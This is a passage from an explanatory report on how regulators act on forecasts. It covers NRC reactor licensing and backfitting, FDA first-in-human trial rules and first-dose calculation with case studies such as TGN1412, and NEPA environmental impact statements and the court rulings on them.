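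2. Within a year of receiving the license, or at the start of construction if that is later, the company gives the NRC a schedule for its inspections and tests. It updates the schedule every six months, and every 30 days in the last year before fuel loading.
3. The company installs the cables at its own risk and inspects them. If they are too close together, it can move them or ask the NRC to amend the license. If the criterion comes from a certified standard design, it also needs an exemption.
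4. Once the cables pass, the company sends the NRC a closure notice with enough information to prove it. The NRC must ensure that the inspection took place, and it publishes its staff's conclusion. If later work disturbs the cables and undermines that conclusion, the company has to report this and show that the criterion is still met.
5. At least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, the NRC announces the intended operation. People whose interests the plant may affect then have 60 days to request a hearing. They must present initial evidence that a criterion has not been or will not be met, and that this would undermine adequate protection of the public.
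6. The Commission finds that all the criteria are met, and the company may load fuel. If it has granted a hearing, it can allow operation in the meantime, provided that it finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

This protects the company from having its whole design challenged again after it has spent its money. In return, the company has to meet criteria it accepted before the money was at stake. But the criteria cover only dangers recognized when the license was written. An inspection of cable routes, for example, would not have revealed the Hosgri Fault.

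### How Vogtle and Summer fared

The first plants to use the combined license were Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia and V.C. Summer 2 and 3 in South Carolina. All four were to be AP1000s, a standard Westinghouse design, and the NRC licensed them in early 2012.

Vogtle began operating seven years late. Its owners had expected to spend about $14 billion and start the reactors in 2016 and 2017, but Unit 3 entered commercial service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, at a total cost of more than $30 billion. The original license contained 875 acceptance criteria, but the NRC let the company merge many of them, which left 398 for Unit 3. The NRC also approved well over 150 amendments to the license. Many covered small departures from the certified design that engineers found necessary during construction, so even a design that the NRC treated as final was partly a forecast.

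In 2021 the NRC sent a special inspection team to Unit 3 after the company disclosed extensive rework. The team found that builders had not kept some safety cables far enough apart, and the NRC issued two findings of low to moderate safety significance. The company corrected the cables before loading fuel, and in August 2022 the NRC found that Unit 3 had met all its criteria. The defect resembled one of Zimmer's, but this time the company had a specified test to pass.

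Summer never got that far. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the owners stopped work that July after spending about $9 billion. The NRC had not refused the project any approval. A state law had let the main owner, South Carolina Electric & Gas, charge customers for financing costs during construction, so customers had already paid for reactors that produced no power. Several executives of the utility's parent company and of Westinghouse later faced criminal charges over what they had said about the project's progress. In October 2025 Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility that held the rest of the project, chose Brookfield Asset Management as a partner to explore finishing the reactors.

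Part 52 therefore reduced the uncertainty about whether the regulator would accept the finished plant, but it did not make the builder more competent. NUREG-1055 gave reason to expect this.

### The backfit rule

A license must also allow for what is learned after approval. Section 50.109 of the NRC's rules limits backfitting, which means requiring changes to a plant or design that the regulator has already approved. The NRC must generally show by analysis both that a change would substantially increase the protection of the public and that this gain justifies the direct and indirect costs.

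The NRC does not have to apply this cost-benefit test when a change is needed to bring a plant into compliance with its license or existing rules, when the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or when the NRC is defining what level of protection counts as adequate. The last exception came out of a lawsuit. The 1985 version of the rule left room for the NRC to weigh costs in deciding what was adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, holding that the agency must secure adequate protection whatever it costs. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988.

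The classification mattered after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. In 2012 the agency ordered plants to prepare portable equipment for cooling reactors after a prolonged loss of power. It justified the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh the cost. Staff later proposed filters for the vents of certain reactors, to trap radioactive material in an accident. Because they treated the filters as an improvement beyond adequate protection, the cost-benefit test applied, and the commissioners did not order them. No regulation defines adequate protection as a single number, so a majority of the five commissioners can largely decide whether the cost-benefit test applies.

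The rule divides the risk of a wrong forecast between the public and the company. The public generally bears the added risk if new evidence shows the danger to be slightly greater than expected, but the company must pay for changes or stop operating the reactor if the evidence shows that protection is inadequate. A fault like the Hosgri, if discovered today after a combined license was issued, would probably count as evidence of inadequate protection.

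### The rewriting of NRC rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations by November 2026. The order calls for a final decision on any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months. It also calls for quicker hearings, a smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun.

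In April 2026, the NRC amended section 52.97, which had allowed the Commission to issue a combined license only after holding a hearing and receiving the advisory committee's report. The Code of Federal Regulations text in force that July no longer mentions either. Another section still requires the Commission to send every application to the committee, which must report on the application's safety aspects. As of July, the NRC had not changed the steps that lead from an acceptance criterion to fuel loading.

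The case for the reform is that the old system produced too many false alarms and too much delay. According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978, both at Vogtle, have entered commercial operation. The order argues that the agency guarded against remote risks and ignored the consequences of doing without the power. NUREG-1055 supports part of this case, finding that frequent regulatory and design changes during construction could overwhelm even competent managers. A builder with a complete design and stable requirements is more likely to build well.

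Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, object that the order weakens the NRC's independence and puts speed ahead of safety. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, which gave the other commissioners reason to wonder whether refusing an application could get them dismissed too. Douglas had worried about pressure from a company's investment, whereas this pressure comes from the government. A fixed deadline also means that when evidence is late, staff must either refuse the application or defer the open question to a later stage.

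The threshold for design changes is riskiest if it hinders changes needed for adequate protection as well as improvements. The AEC learned of the Hosgri Fault when construction at Diablo Canyon was well under way, so PG&E had to redo much of the plant's earthquake design. The harder it is to order such changes, the more accurate the first forecast has to be. But NUREG-1055 found that the NRC had been poor at judging, before construction, which companies could build what they promised.

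## Drug trials and the first dose set from animal data

The FDA allows a new drug's first human trial on a forecast based mainly on animal data. The trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The NRC must approve a reactor before construction starts, but a drug trial can go ahead without any decision from the FDA. This arrangement relies on starting with few people and low doses, and on the FDA's power to halt a trial at any time.

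### The investigational new drug application

Before giving an unapproved drug to people, a trial's sponsor (the company, university or other body responsible for it) must file an investigational new drug application (IND). Part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Investigational New Drug Application* (eCFR, 1987), requires the IND to include a plan for the coming year, a protocol for each study, details of the drug's manufacture, any earlier human experience with it, and a brochure telling the doctors who run the trial about the drug's known and likely effects.

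The forecast is in the section on pharmacology and toxicology, where the sponsor describes the animal and laboratory studies that led it to conclude that the trial would be reasonably safe. The sponsor must also identify the people who drew that conclusion and give their qualifications.

The rules require more evidence as more people take the drug. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people and studies side effects as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients, usually no more than several hundred, and Phase 3 may involve several thousand. A Phase 1 protocol can be an outline, but it must specify in detail whatever is critical to safety, such as blood tests. An institutional review board, a committee that protects participants in medical research, must approve each study.

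### The 30-day clock and the clinical hold

The FDA can let a trial start before the 30 days are up, or stop it with a clinical hold. Under a hold, nobody in a proposed study may receive the drug. A study already running cannot recruit new participants, and those taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

In Phase 1 the FDA may order a hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the investigator brochure is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. (Another ground covers the exclusion of men or women who could have children from some trials for life-threatening diseases.) The ground for missing information matters a great deal because it lets the FDA stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. Although the sponsor may proceed if the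 agency stays silent, gaps in the sponsor's evidence can justify a hold. In Phases 2 and 3 the FDA may also order a hold if a study's design is clearly too poor to meet its aims.

Unless participants are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the matter with the sponsor before ordering a hold. If that fails, the hold takes effect at once, and the FDA must send the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days. When the FDA wrote these rules in 1987, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that the procedure had to suit a process that gives reviewers little time.

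A hold reverses the default, so the trial can't restart without the FDA's permission. Once the sponsor has submitted a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to answer, but the hold stays in place if the agency misses that deadline.

The 30-day wait applies only to the original application. A sponsor that later wants to exceed the dose in its protocol or add a new study must send the FDA an amendment and get the review board's approval, but it may then proceed immediately. The FDA therefore has to notice a risky change and order a hold, whereas a company with a nuclear construction permit must still get an operating license.

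### Reporting harm and ending a trial

The sponsor must notify the FDA and every participating investigator of any suspected drug reaction that is both serious and unexpected. The deadline is 15 calendar days after the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting. For an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, it is 7 days after the sponsor first receives the information.

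A reaction is "unexpected" if it is not in the investigator's brochure, or if it is more severe or specific than the brochure indicates. For example, if the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. Under the rule, a difference between forecast and result triggers a report.

A sponsor that finds an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the affected studies within five working days. This rule is weak because the five days start when the sponsor reaches that judgment, which may be long after the first injury. The FDA can also terminate the IND, which ends every trial under it and requires the sponsor to recall or dispose of its unused stock. Normally the agency proposes termination and gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If the danger is immediate and substantial, it terminates the IND first and offers a hearing afterward.

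### Calculating the first dose

The sponsor has to convert what it learned from animals into a number of milligrams. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) sets out a recommended method for healthy adult volunteers:

1. In each species, find the highest tested dose that did not significantly increase adverse effects compared with untreated animals. This is the "no observed adverse effect level". Suppose that in rats it is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight.
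2. Convert this to a human equivalent dose. The method assumes that equal doses per square meter of body surface have equal effects. A standard rat has 6 kg of weight per square meter of surface and a standard human 37, so the equivalent is 50 × 6/37, or about 8.1 mg/kg.
3. Choose the most relevant species or, if nobody knows which that is, the one with the lowest human equivalent.
4. Divide by a safety factor, normally 10. The maximum starting dose is then 0.81 mg/kg, or about 49 mg for a person weighing 60 kg.
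5. Compare the result with the dose at which the drug starts to have its intended effect, and consider starting lower if that dose is smaller.

| Species | Dose without adverse effects | Human equivalent | Starting dose after a tenfold margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rat | 50 mg/kg | 50 × 6/37 = 8.1 mg/kg | 0.81 mg/kg |
| Dog | 15 mg/kg | 15 × 20/37 = 8.1 mg/kg | 0.81 mg/kg |
| Monkey | 50 mg/kg | 50 × 12/37 = 16.2 mg/kg | 1.6 mg/kg |

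The conversion also adds some caution. Early research on cancer drugs found that toxic doses scaled with body surface area, which grows roughly as weight to the power 0.67. Other researchers reanalyzed those drugs and found that a power of 0.75 fitted better, which would raise the human equivalent of the rat dose to about 12 mg/kg. The FDA kept 0.67, partly because it gives a lower dose and partly because nobody had data showing which conversion works best for doses that cause no harm.

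The tenfold factor has no probability attached to it, and the guidance calls it "a historically accepted value". It allows for people being more sensitive than animals, for differences in how species absorb and break down a drug, and for effects that animals can't report, such as headaches. Evaluators should raise it if injuries are irreversible or occur without warning, if toxicity rises steeply with dose, if no drug with the same biological target has been tested in people, or if the animals are a poor model for humans. How much to raise it is largely a matter of judgment.

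### Raising the dose

The guidance covers only the first dose, which is often too small to treat anyone. In a typical Phase 1 trial, six volunteers take a single dose of the drug and two take a placebo. Doctors study their symptoms, blood tests and drug levels before giving a new group a higher dose. Later groups take the drug repeatedly. The protocol sets a maximum dose and lists the results that would stop further dose increases. With each group, the doctors can rely more on human data and less on the animal forecast.

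Such small groups reveal only common harms. If a dose injures one person in ten, the chance that at least one of six volunteers is injured is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If it injures one in a hundred, the chance is only 6%.

Staggered dosing limits how many people a bad dose can hurt. One volunteer takes the drug and another takes the placebo, while the rest of the group waits, often for 24 hours. The method works only if the harm appears before the wait ends.

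### Three missed dangers

In three well-known trials, the regulator let the study proceed and the participants suffered severe injuries that the animal tests had not predicted.

| Drug | Regulator | Given the drug in the affected group | When serious illness appeared | Outcome |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Fialuridine, 1993 | FDA, United States | 15 patients | Week 13 | 5 deaths, 2 survivors with liver transplants |
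| TGN1412, 2006 | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), United Kingdom | 6 healthy men | Within hours | All in intensive care, all survived |
| BIA 10-2474, 2016 | National Agency for the Safety of Medicines (ANSM), France | 6 healthy men | Day 5 | 1 death, neurological symptoms reported in 4 others |

#### Fialuridine

In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a 24-week trial of fialuridine, an antiviral drug for chronic hepatitis B that patients had previously taken for up to four weeks. Fifteen patients were to take 0.1 or 0.25 mg/kg a day. In week 13 one of them suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. Doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued. Seven patients became severely ill, and five of them died.

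Fialuridine damaged mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Later research found that human mitochondria have a transporter protein that lets the drug in, and that mouse mitochondria lack it. A lower first dose would not have exposed the problem, since the patients felt well for weeks while the injury developed. Stopping the trial at the first severe case was also too late to protect other patients.

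Investigators disagreed about whether there had been earlier warnings. An FDA task force concluded that signs of toxicity had appeared in the shorter trials and that doctors had attributed them to hepatitis or other causes. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reviewed the same trials in 1995 and largely cleared the researchers. Such signs are easier to see in hindsight, but when a drug harms the organ it is meant to treat, the damage is hard to tell apart from the disease.

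In 1994 the FDA proposed changing its reporting rules so that sponsors would take more seriously the possibility that a drug had caused a death or injury. The current rules, from 2010, address the problem more directly by requiring sponsors to report events that the disease commonly causes if they occur more often among people taking the drug than in a comparison group. All the patients in the NIH trial took fialuridine, so a comparison group would have had to come from outside the trial.

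#### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to CD28, a protein on their surface. Its German developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. The MHRA approved a first trial in healthy volunteers, and the contractor Parexel ran it at Northwick Park Hospital in London. On March 13, 2006, six men received the antibody and two received a placebo, about ten minutes apart.

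Within about 90 minutes the six men had headaches, pain, nausea and fever. Their T cells were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the immune system's chemical signals, and several organs began to fail. All six survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Most or all of the men had already received their infusions when the first symptoms appeared, so waiting a day after the first man's infusion would have spared the other five.

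The starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg put six men in intensive care, though it had looked very cautious. It was one five-hundredth of the 50 mg/kg that monkeys had tolerated. The FDA's usual conversion treats 50 mg/kg in monkeys as equivalent to about 16 mg/kg in people, so a tenfold margin would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg. The guidance makes an exception for large proteins injected into the bloodstream, which it scales by weight alone. Applying that exception mechanically to this antibody, with the same tenfold margin, would have allowed 5 mg/kg, fifty times the dose the men received.

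In 2010, British researchers suggested that the monkeys did not react like people because some of the human T cells that respond most strongly to TGN1412 carry CD28, while the matching monkey cells do not. A safety margin allows for people reacting at a lower dose than the animal, but it can't help when the animal will not react in that way at any dose. The 50 mg/kg dose then gives no information about the danger, even after it is divided by 500.

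Tests on human blood cells had not revealed the danger either. In those tests the antibody was in solution, where it provoked little response. When researchers later fixed it to a surface, the cells released cytokines.

The FDA had anticipated part of this in its 2005 guidance. It warned that animal data on some biological drugs may be of very limited use, and that the lowest active dose may be a better guide to toxicity for some drugs, including monoclonal antibodies, the class to which TGN1412 belongs.

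#### Starting from the lowest active dose

After the accident, a British government expert group recommended basing the first dose of such drugs on the "minimum anticipated biological effect level", the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. Researchers estimate this level using human cells and other data, rather than finding a harmless dose in animals and reducing it.

One way to estimate an antibody's effect is to calculate the share of its target proteins that it will occupy. If C is the antibody's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the targets, the share is C/(C + K). The first dose of TGN1412 was 0.1 mg/kg, or 7 mg for a man weighing 70 kg. Spread through 2.5 liters of plasma, that gives a concentration of about 18.7 nanomolar. K was about 1.9 nanomolar, so the dose would have occupied roughly 91% of the targets and had close to the maximum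 effect. A dose that occupied 10% would be about 0.001 mg/kg, some 90 times smaller.

A later trial lends some support to this approach. A Russian company gave healthy volunteers the same antibody under another name, starting at one-thousandth of the London dose, and they tolerated gradual increases without a cytokine storm.

The method still depends on measuring the right effect. If researchers had relied only on the original test in solution, they would have judged the antibody far less active than it was. Researchers also have no single agreed way to calculate the level, and some calculations give a dose as high as the one from animal toxicity. If the estimate is too low, the trial needs more dose increases, and in cancer trials more patients take a dose too low to help them.

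In a 2007 guideline, the European Medicines Agency recommended this starting point for high-risk drugs, along with staggered dosing. The FDA still listed its 2005 guidance as final in August 2026.

#### BIA 10-2474

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474 to block an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. The ANSM authorized the trial in June 2015, and a contractor, Biotrial, ran it in Rennes. The first volunteers took single doses of 0.25 mg, and later groups took up to 100 mg. Others then took daily doses of up to 20 mg. By then, 84 people had received the drug without serious harm.

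The next group began taking 50 mg a day on January 6, 2016. On the evening of the fifth day, one man went to the hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The hospitalized man died on January 17, and officials reported neurological symptoms in four of the others.

Staggering the first dose by a day would not have helped, since the harm took five days to appear. Stopping when the first man fell ill would at least have spared the others another dose. French government inspectors criticized Biotrial for not checking his condition before continuing, not informing the other volunteers, and notifying the authorities late.

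Experts convened by the ANSM also questioned the dose. Much smaller doses already blocked nearly all of the target enzyme, so the researchers could learn little more about the intended effect by giving 50 mg, while exposing volunteers to any unintended effects. In 2017 a laboratory study found that the compound also blocked several other enzymes in human nerve cells, which is a plausible but unproven cause of the injuries.

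The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline later that year. Sponsors should now justify the maximum dose as well as the first dose, set stopping rules in advance, and review the results of each step before starting the next, including when volunteers take repeated doses. The 2007 version had concentrated on the start of a trial, which is when the TGN1412 trial went wrong.

### How well animals predict human toxicity

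Measuring how often animal tests fail takes more than three disasters. Harry Olson and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2000, using data from twelve drug companies on 150 compounds that had caused 221 kinds of toxicity in people. Tests in rodents and other animals together had predicted 71% of these. Non-rodents alone, mostly dogs and monkeys, predicted 63%, and rodents alone 43%. The tests were best at predicting harm to the blood, gut and heart, and worst at predicting skin reactions. The toxicities they predicted had usually appeared in the animals within the first month of testing.

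Every compound in the study had harmed people, so 29% is the rate at which animal tests missed harm. The study could not measure false alarms because it included no compounds that were safe in people.

A 2017 study by Thomas Monticello and colleagues, for a consortium of drug companies, covered 182 compounds and counted both kinds of error. Animal tests detected 48% of the toxicities that later appeared in people, and correctly gave no warning in 84% of the cases where none appeared. Out of 100 comparisons, these rates imply roughly the following:

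| | Toxicity in people | No toxicity in people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Animal tests gave a warning | 10 | 13 |
| Animal tests gave no warning | 10 | 67 |

A clean animal result was therefore right about 86% of the time. That was only slightly better than the base rate, since about 80% of the comparisons showed no human toxicity. Jarrod Bailey and other critics of animal testing had reached a similar conclusion in 2014 from a database of more than 2,000 drugs.

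Warnings from animal tests were right less than half the time. Some of the apparent false alarms may have prevented harm, though, because researchers who see liver damage in dogs keep the human dose below the level that caused it.

Volunteers in early trials still rarely suffer serious harm. In 2015 Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues examined 394 Phase 1 trials of non-cancer drugs that Pfizer had run at its own units between 2004 and 2011. Of the 11,028 healthy people who took a study drug, about two-thirds had adverse events, most of them mild. Nobody died, and 11 of the 34 serious events were related to the drug, about one for every 1,000 participants.

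These trials were all run by one experienced company, and even with no deaths among 11,000 people, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,700. The record also reflects the whole procedure, including low starting doses and close monitoring. Since animal tests miss about half of later toxicities by the consortium's count, raising doses in small steps probably explains much of the safety record.

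### Holds and false alarms

The FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* describes a study prompted by concern among patients with rare diseases that drug development was too slow. The agency's drug center placed holds on 125 of the 1,410 new INDs it received in fiscal year 2013, or about 9%. Awesome Capital (2024), a blog, cites a similar FDA figure for cancer drugs, with holds on 75 of 956 products submitted from 2014 to 2017. Two-thirds of those holds came before Phase 1 began, usually over safety, the first dose, the plan for raising it, or who could take part.

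Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported that holds had risen 36% since 2014. Awesome Capital repeats Wall Street Journal figures showing that holds rose 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose 43%, so holds per application rose about 16%. The cause could be stricter reviewers, riskier drugs or less experienced sponsors.

The FDA objects to trials more often than it puts them on hold. It has said that it resolves most potential holds by discussion, particularly when the problem is inadequate monitoring of patients. A sponsor may agree to a lower dose or an extra blood test, and the trial then starts on time and isn't counted as a hold.

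We can't tell from these figures how many holds were false alarms. If the sponsor changes the trial and it goes well, the change may have prevented an injury or been unnecessary. If the sponsor abandons the trial, nobody learns how people would have reacted to the drug. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) warns that holds can make development significantly longer and more expensive, especially for small companies, so even a legally temporary hold may end a project.

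Many more false alarms probably occur inside companies, which drop compounds after a bad animal result and never file an IND. Records of stopped trials are little help in counting these cases because they omit compounds that never reached a trial. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classified 28,561 stopped trials and found that 977, about 3.4%, had ended because of safety or side effects, while 37% had failed to enroll enough people.

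The ulcer drug omeprazole is a rare case in which a false alarm from animal tests was discovered. In the 1980s its developer, Astra, suspended human trials after rats given high doses for most of their lives developed stomach tumors. Researchers traced the tumors to a hormone that rises steeply in rats when the drug suppresses stomach acid, and the trials resumed. Omeprazole became one of the most widely used drugs in the world. A company with a less promising compound, or less money, might not have paid for that research.

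The US government is trying to make the first step faster. In June 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot program in which outside research institutions would assess the material for an IND and make recommendations (Mondaq, *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*, 2026). Sponsors would submit the application in parts and get comments as they went, and the FDA would keep full authority over the trial (Mondaq, *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials*, 2026). The FDA (2026) announced the final design and opened the pilot to applications on September 15. One aim is to reduce the need for holds by finding problems earlier.

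The pilot may save less time than its supporters expect. Most delays in early trials arise at the trial sites, according to Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director who now works for a company that runs trials (BioSpace, *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*).

### Replacing some animal tests

In December 2022 Congress changed the drug law to make clear that sponsors may support a trial with evidence from methods other than animal tests. BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials* reports that in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies and other therapies in favor of AI models and organoids, which are small pieces of human tissue grown in a laboratory. In June 2026 officials promised more guidance, along with advice on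 using computer models to choose doses, according to Fierce Biotech's *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials*. That month, Part 312 still required a summary of the drug's toxic effects in animals and in laboratory tests.

Antibodies are a sensible place to start, because many bind to human proteins but barely react with the animal versions. Some evidence also suggests that human tissue can reveal harm that animal tests miss. In 2022 Lorna Ewart and colleagues tested 27 drugs on chips lined with human liver cells. The chips flagged 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers and none of the harmless ones. However, the sample was small, and the lead researchers worked for Emulate, which makes the chips. Other researchers gave fialuridine to mice with livers grown largely from human cells, and the mice developed liver failure, but the researchers already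 knew which injury to look for.

A liver chip can't reveal an injury to the brain, and a two-week test may miss an injury that takes three months to appear. Human cells also need the right conditions to react as they would in the body. Laboratory tests of TGN1412 on human cells didn't show the danger until researchers changed how they presented the antibody to the cells.

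## Environmental impact statements and forecasts that bind only procedure

Before a US federal agency carries out or approves a major project, it must forecast the environmental effects, but it may go ahead however bad the forecast is. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, covers projects that the government builds or pays for, and private projects that need its permission, such as nuclear reactors. The agency that makes the decision is also responsible for the forecast.

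### From screening to decision

An agency first decides how much analysis a proposal needs. Under the current text of Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), it needs none if the proposal falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that NEPA created, has estimated that about 95% of reviews end there. If a proposal is not excluded and its effects are probably minor or unknown, the agency writes a short environmental assessment, which ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement (EIS). Fewer than 1% of reviews reach that stage. The usual procedure for a full statement has five steps:

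1. The agency announces that it will prepare a statement and asks the public for comments on alternatives and effects.
2. It publishes a draft. This describes the reasonably foreseeable effects, the harm that the project cannot avoid, any irreversible commitment of federal resources, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including not going ahead.
3. Other agencies, state and tribal governments, and the public comment on the draft.
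4. The agency publishes a final statement, in which it responds to the comments and discusses responsible opposing views.
5. In a record of decision, it names the option it has chosen, explains why, and lists the measures it has adopted to reduce the harm, known as mitigation.

The statute does not mention drafts or records of decision. Both came from regulations that the Council issued in 1978 under an order by President Jimmy Carter. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Council had no authority to bind other agencies, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025, and the regulations ended that April. The Council received about 108,000 comments on the repeal, most of them form letters, and confirmed it without changes in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing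 Regulations* (2026). Each agency's own procedures are now the main working rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Congress had already amended the statute in 2023. Agencies now have to forecast only "reasonably foreseeable" effects. They must finish the statement by a deadline and keep it to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. The company that wants the project may write the statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for its contents. Since July 2025, companies have also been able to pay 125% of the statement's expected cost to have it finished within a year.

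### The ski resort and the mule deer

In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service's impact statement compared five levels of development, from none to a resort for 10,500 skiers. The agency estimated that new building on private land nearby might reduce the valley's mule deer herd by 15%. In comments on the draft, the state's game department said the loss could exceed 50%. The Forest Service summarized that view in the final statement and then approved a permit for a resort of 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option.

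Opponents sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Forest Service first had to develop a complete plan for protecting the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), writing that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It held that an agency must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail but need not adopt any. The Forest Service could lawfully have issued the permit even if it had expected the resort to wipe out the whole herd, provided that it had studied and disclosed the loss.

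Other statutes do set limits. The Endangered Species Act, for instance, requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardize the survival of a listed species, but the mule deer was not listed. Nobody built the resort, so we don't know which forecast was closer.

### How courts review a forecast

Opponents of a project challenge its environmental impact statement under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an "arbitrary and capricious" decision. The judge reviews whether the agency considered the important effects and gave reasonable grounds for its conclusions, but does not decide whether the forecast is correct.

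The leading case on uncertain science is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived reactor waste, once sealed in a salt formation, would release nothing into the environment. The NRC conceded that water might get in and called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". An appeals court objected that the zero-release assumption prevented this uncertainty from affecting any reactor's license.

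The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the NRC. The agency had disclosed the uncertainty, and its figure of zero was one entry in a table that overstated other releases, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The Court added that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

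This rule has a good reason behind it, because judges are poorly placed to settle disputes about geology, but it makes judicial review weakest where forecasts are least certain. The argument about the table is doubtful, because overstating the gas released in the first decades is little evidence about leaks thousands of years later. The United States still has no permanent repository for power-plant waste, so nobody has tested the assumption. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit set a limit by ruling that the NRC also had to consider what would happen if no repository ever opened.

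*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) dealt with evidence that arrives after the final impact statement. The Army Corps of Engineers was building Elk Creek Dam in Oregon and had forecast how much the dam would cloud a famous fishing river. The Corps had checked its computer model unusually well, comparing predictions for a neighboring dam with measurements taken once that dam was running. Later, a memorandum by two state biologists suggested that Elk Creek Dam would harm fishing downstream, and a soil survey gave some reason to expect cloudier water than the Corps had forecast.

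The Supreme Court held that an agency must supplement its statement if it still has a major action to take and new information shows significant effects it has not already considered. It need not do so for every new fact, because then it might never reach a decision. The agency judges whether the information is significant, and a court accepts that judgment if it is reasoned. The Corps won on this point because two independent experts it had hired found serious faults in the study behind the memorandum. The Council's regulation on supplements is no longer in force, but the Court also derived the duty from NEPA's purpose.

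The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers never finished the dam. The Corps says construction stopped in 1988 at 83 feet, a third of the planned height. It had not appealed a separate ruling that it had neglected the combined effects of three dams on the river, and a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record describes further studies until 1995 under a court injunction. In 2008 the Corps blasted a notch in the structure to let the creek through. NEPA could not forbid the dam, but the lawsuit delayed it long enough for the government to change its mind.

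In 2025 the Supreme Court required courts to defer more to agencies. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the Board for not fully analyzing the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). It held that an agency need not assess separate projects that the railway might encourage, and that courts should not "micromanage" an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its review if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to refuse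 the railway because of what others did with the oil.

*Baltimore Gas* concerned the value an agency assigns to an uncertain effect. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* also gives the agency wide discretion over which effects to examine, so it can leave out some of the hardest questions. The Court added that a flaw in a statement need not undo the approval unless correcting it might have changed the agency's decision. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error. Glicksman (2025), in the title of a critical response, mocks the idea that sweeping deference to agencies is "all of a sudden" a bedrock principle. A year earlier the same Court had stopped deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. It distinguishes forecasts from statutes on the ground that a forecast is a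 judgment of fact and policy, on which the agency knows more than a judge.

### What an agency must do when it lacks information

The Council's 1978 regulations required a "worst case analysis" when an agency could not get important information. Critics objected that this gave too much weight to speculative disasters, and in 1986 the Council replaced the requirement. Under the new rule, an agency had to obtain missing information essential to choosing among the alternatives, unless the cost was exorbitant. If it was, the agency had to state what was missing and why it mattered, summarize the credible evidence, and evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted methods. It had to include unlikely catastrophes if credible science supported the analysis. In *Robertson* the Supreme Court upheld the change and ruled that NEPA itself does not require a worst case analysis.

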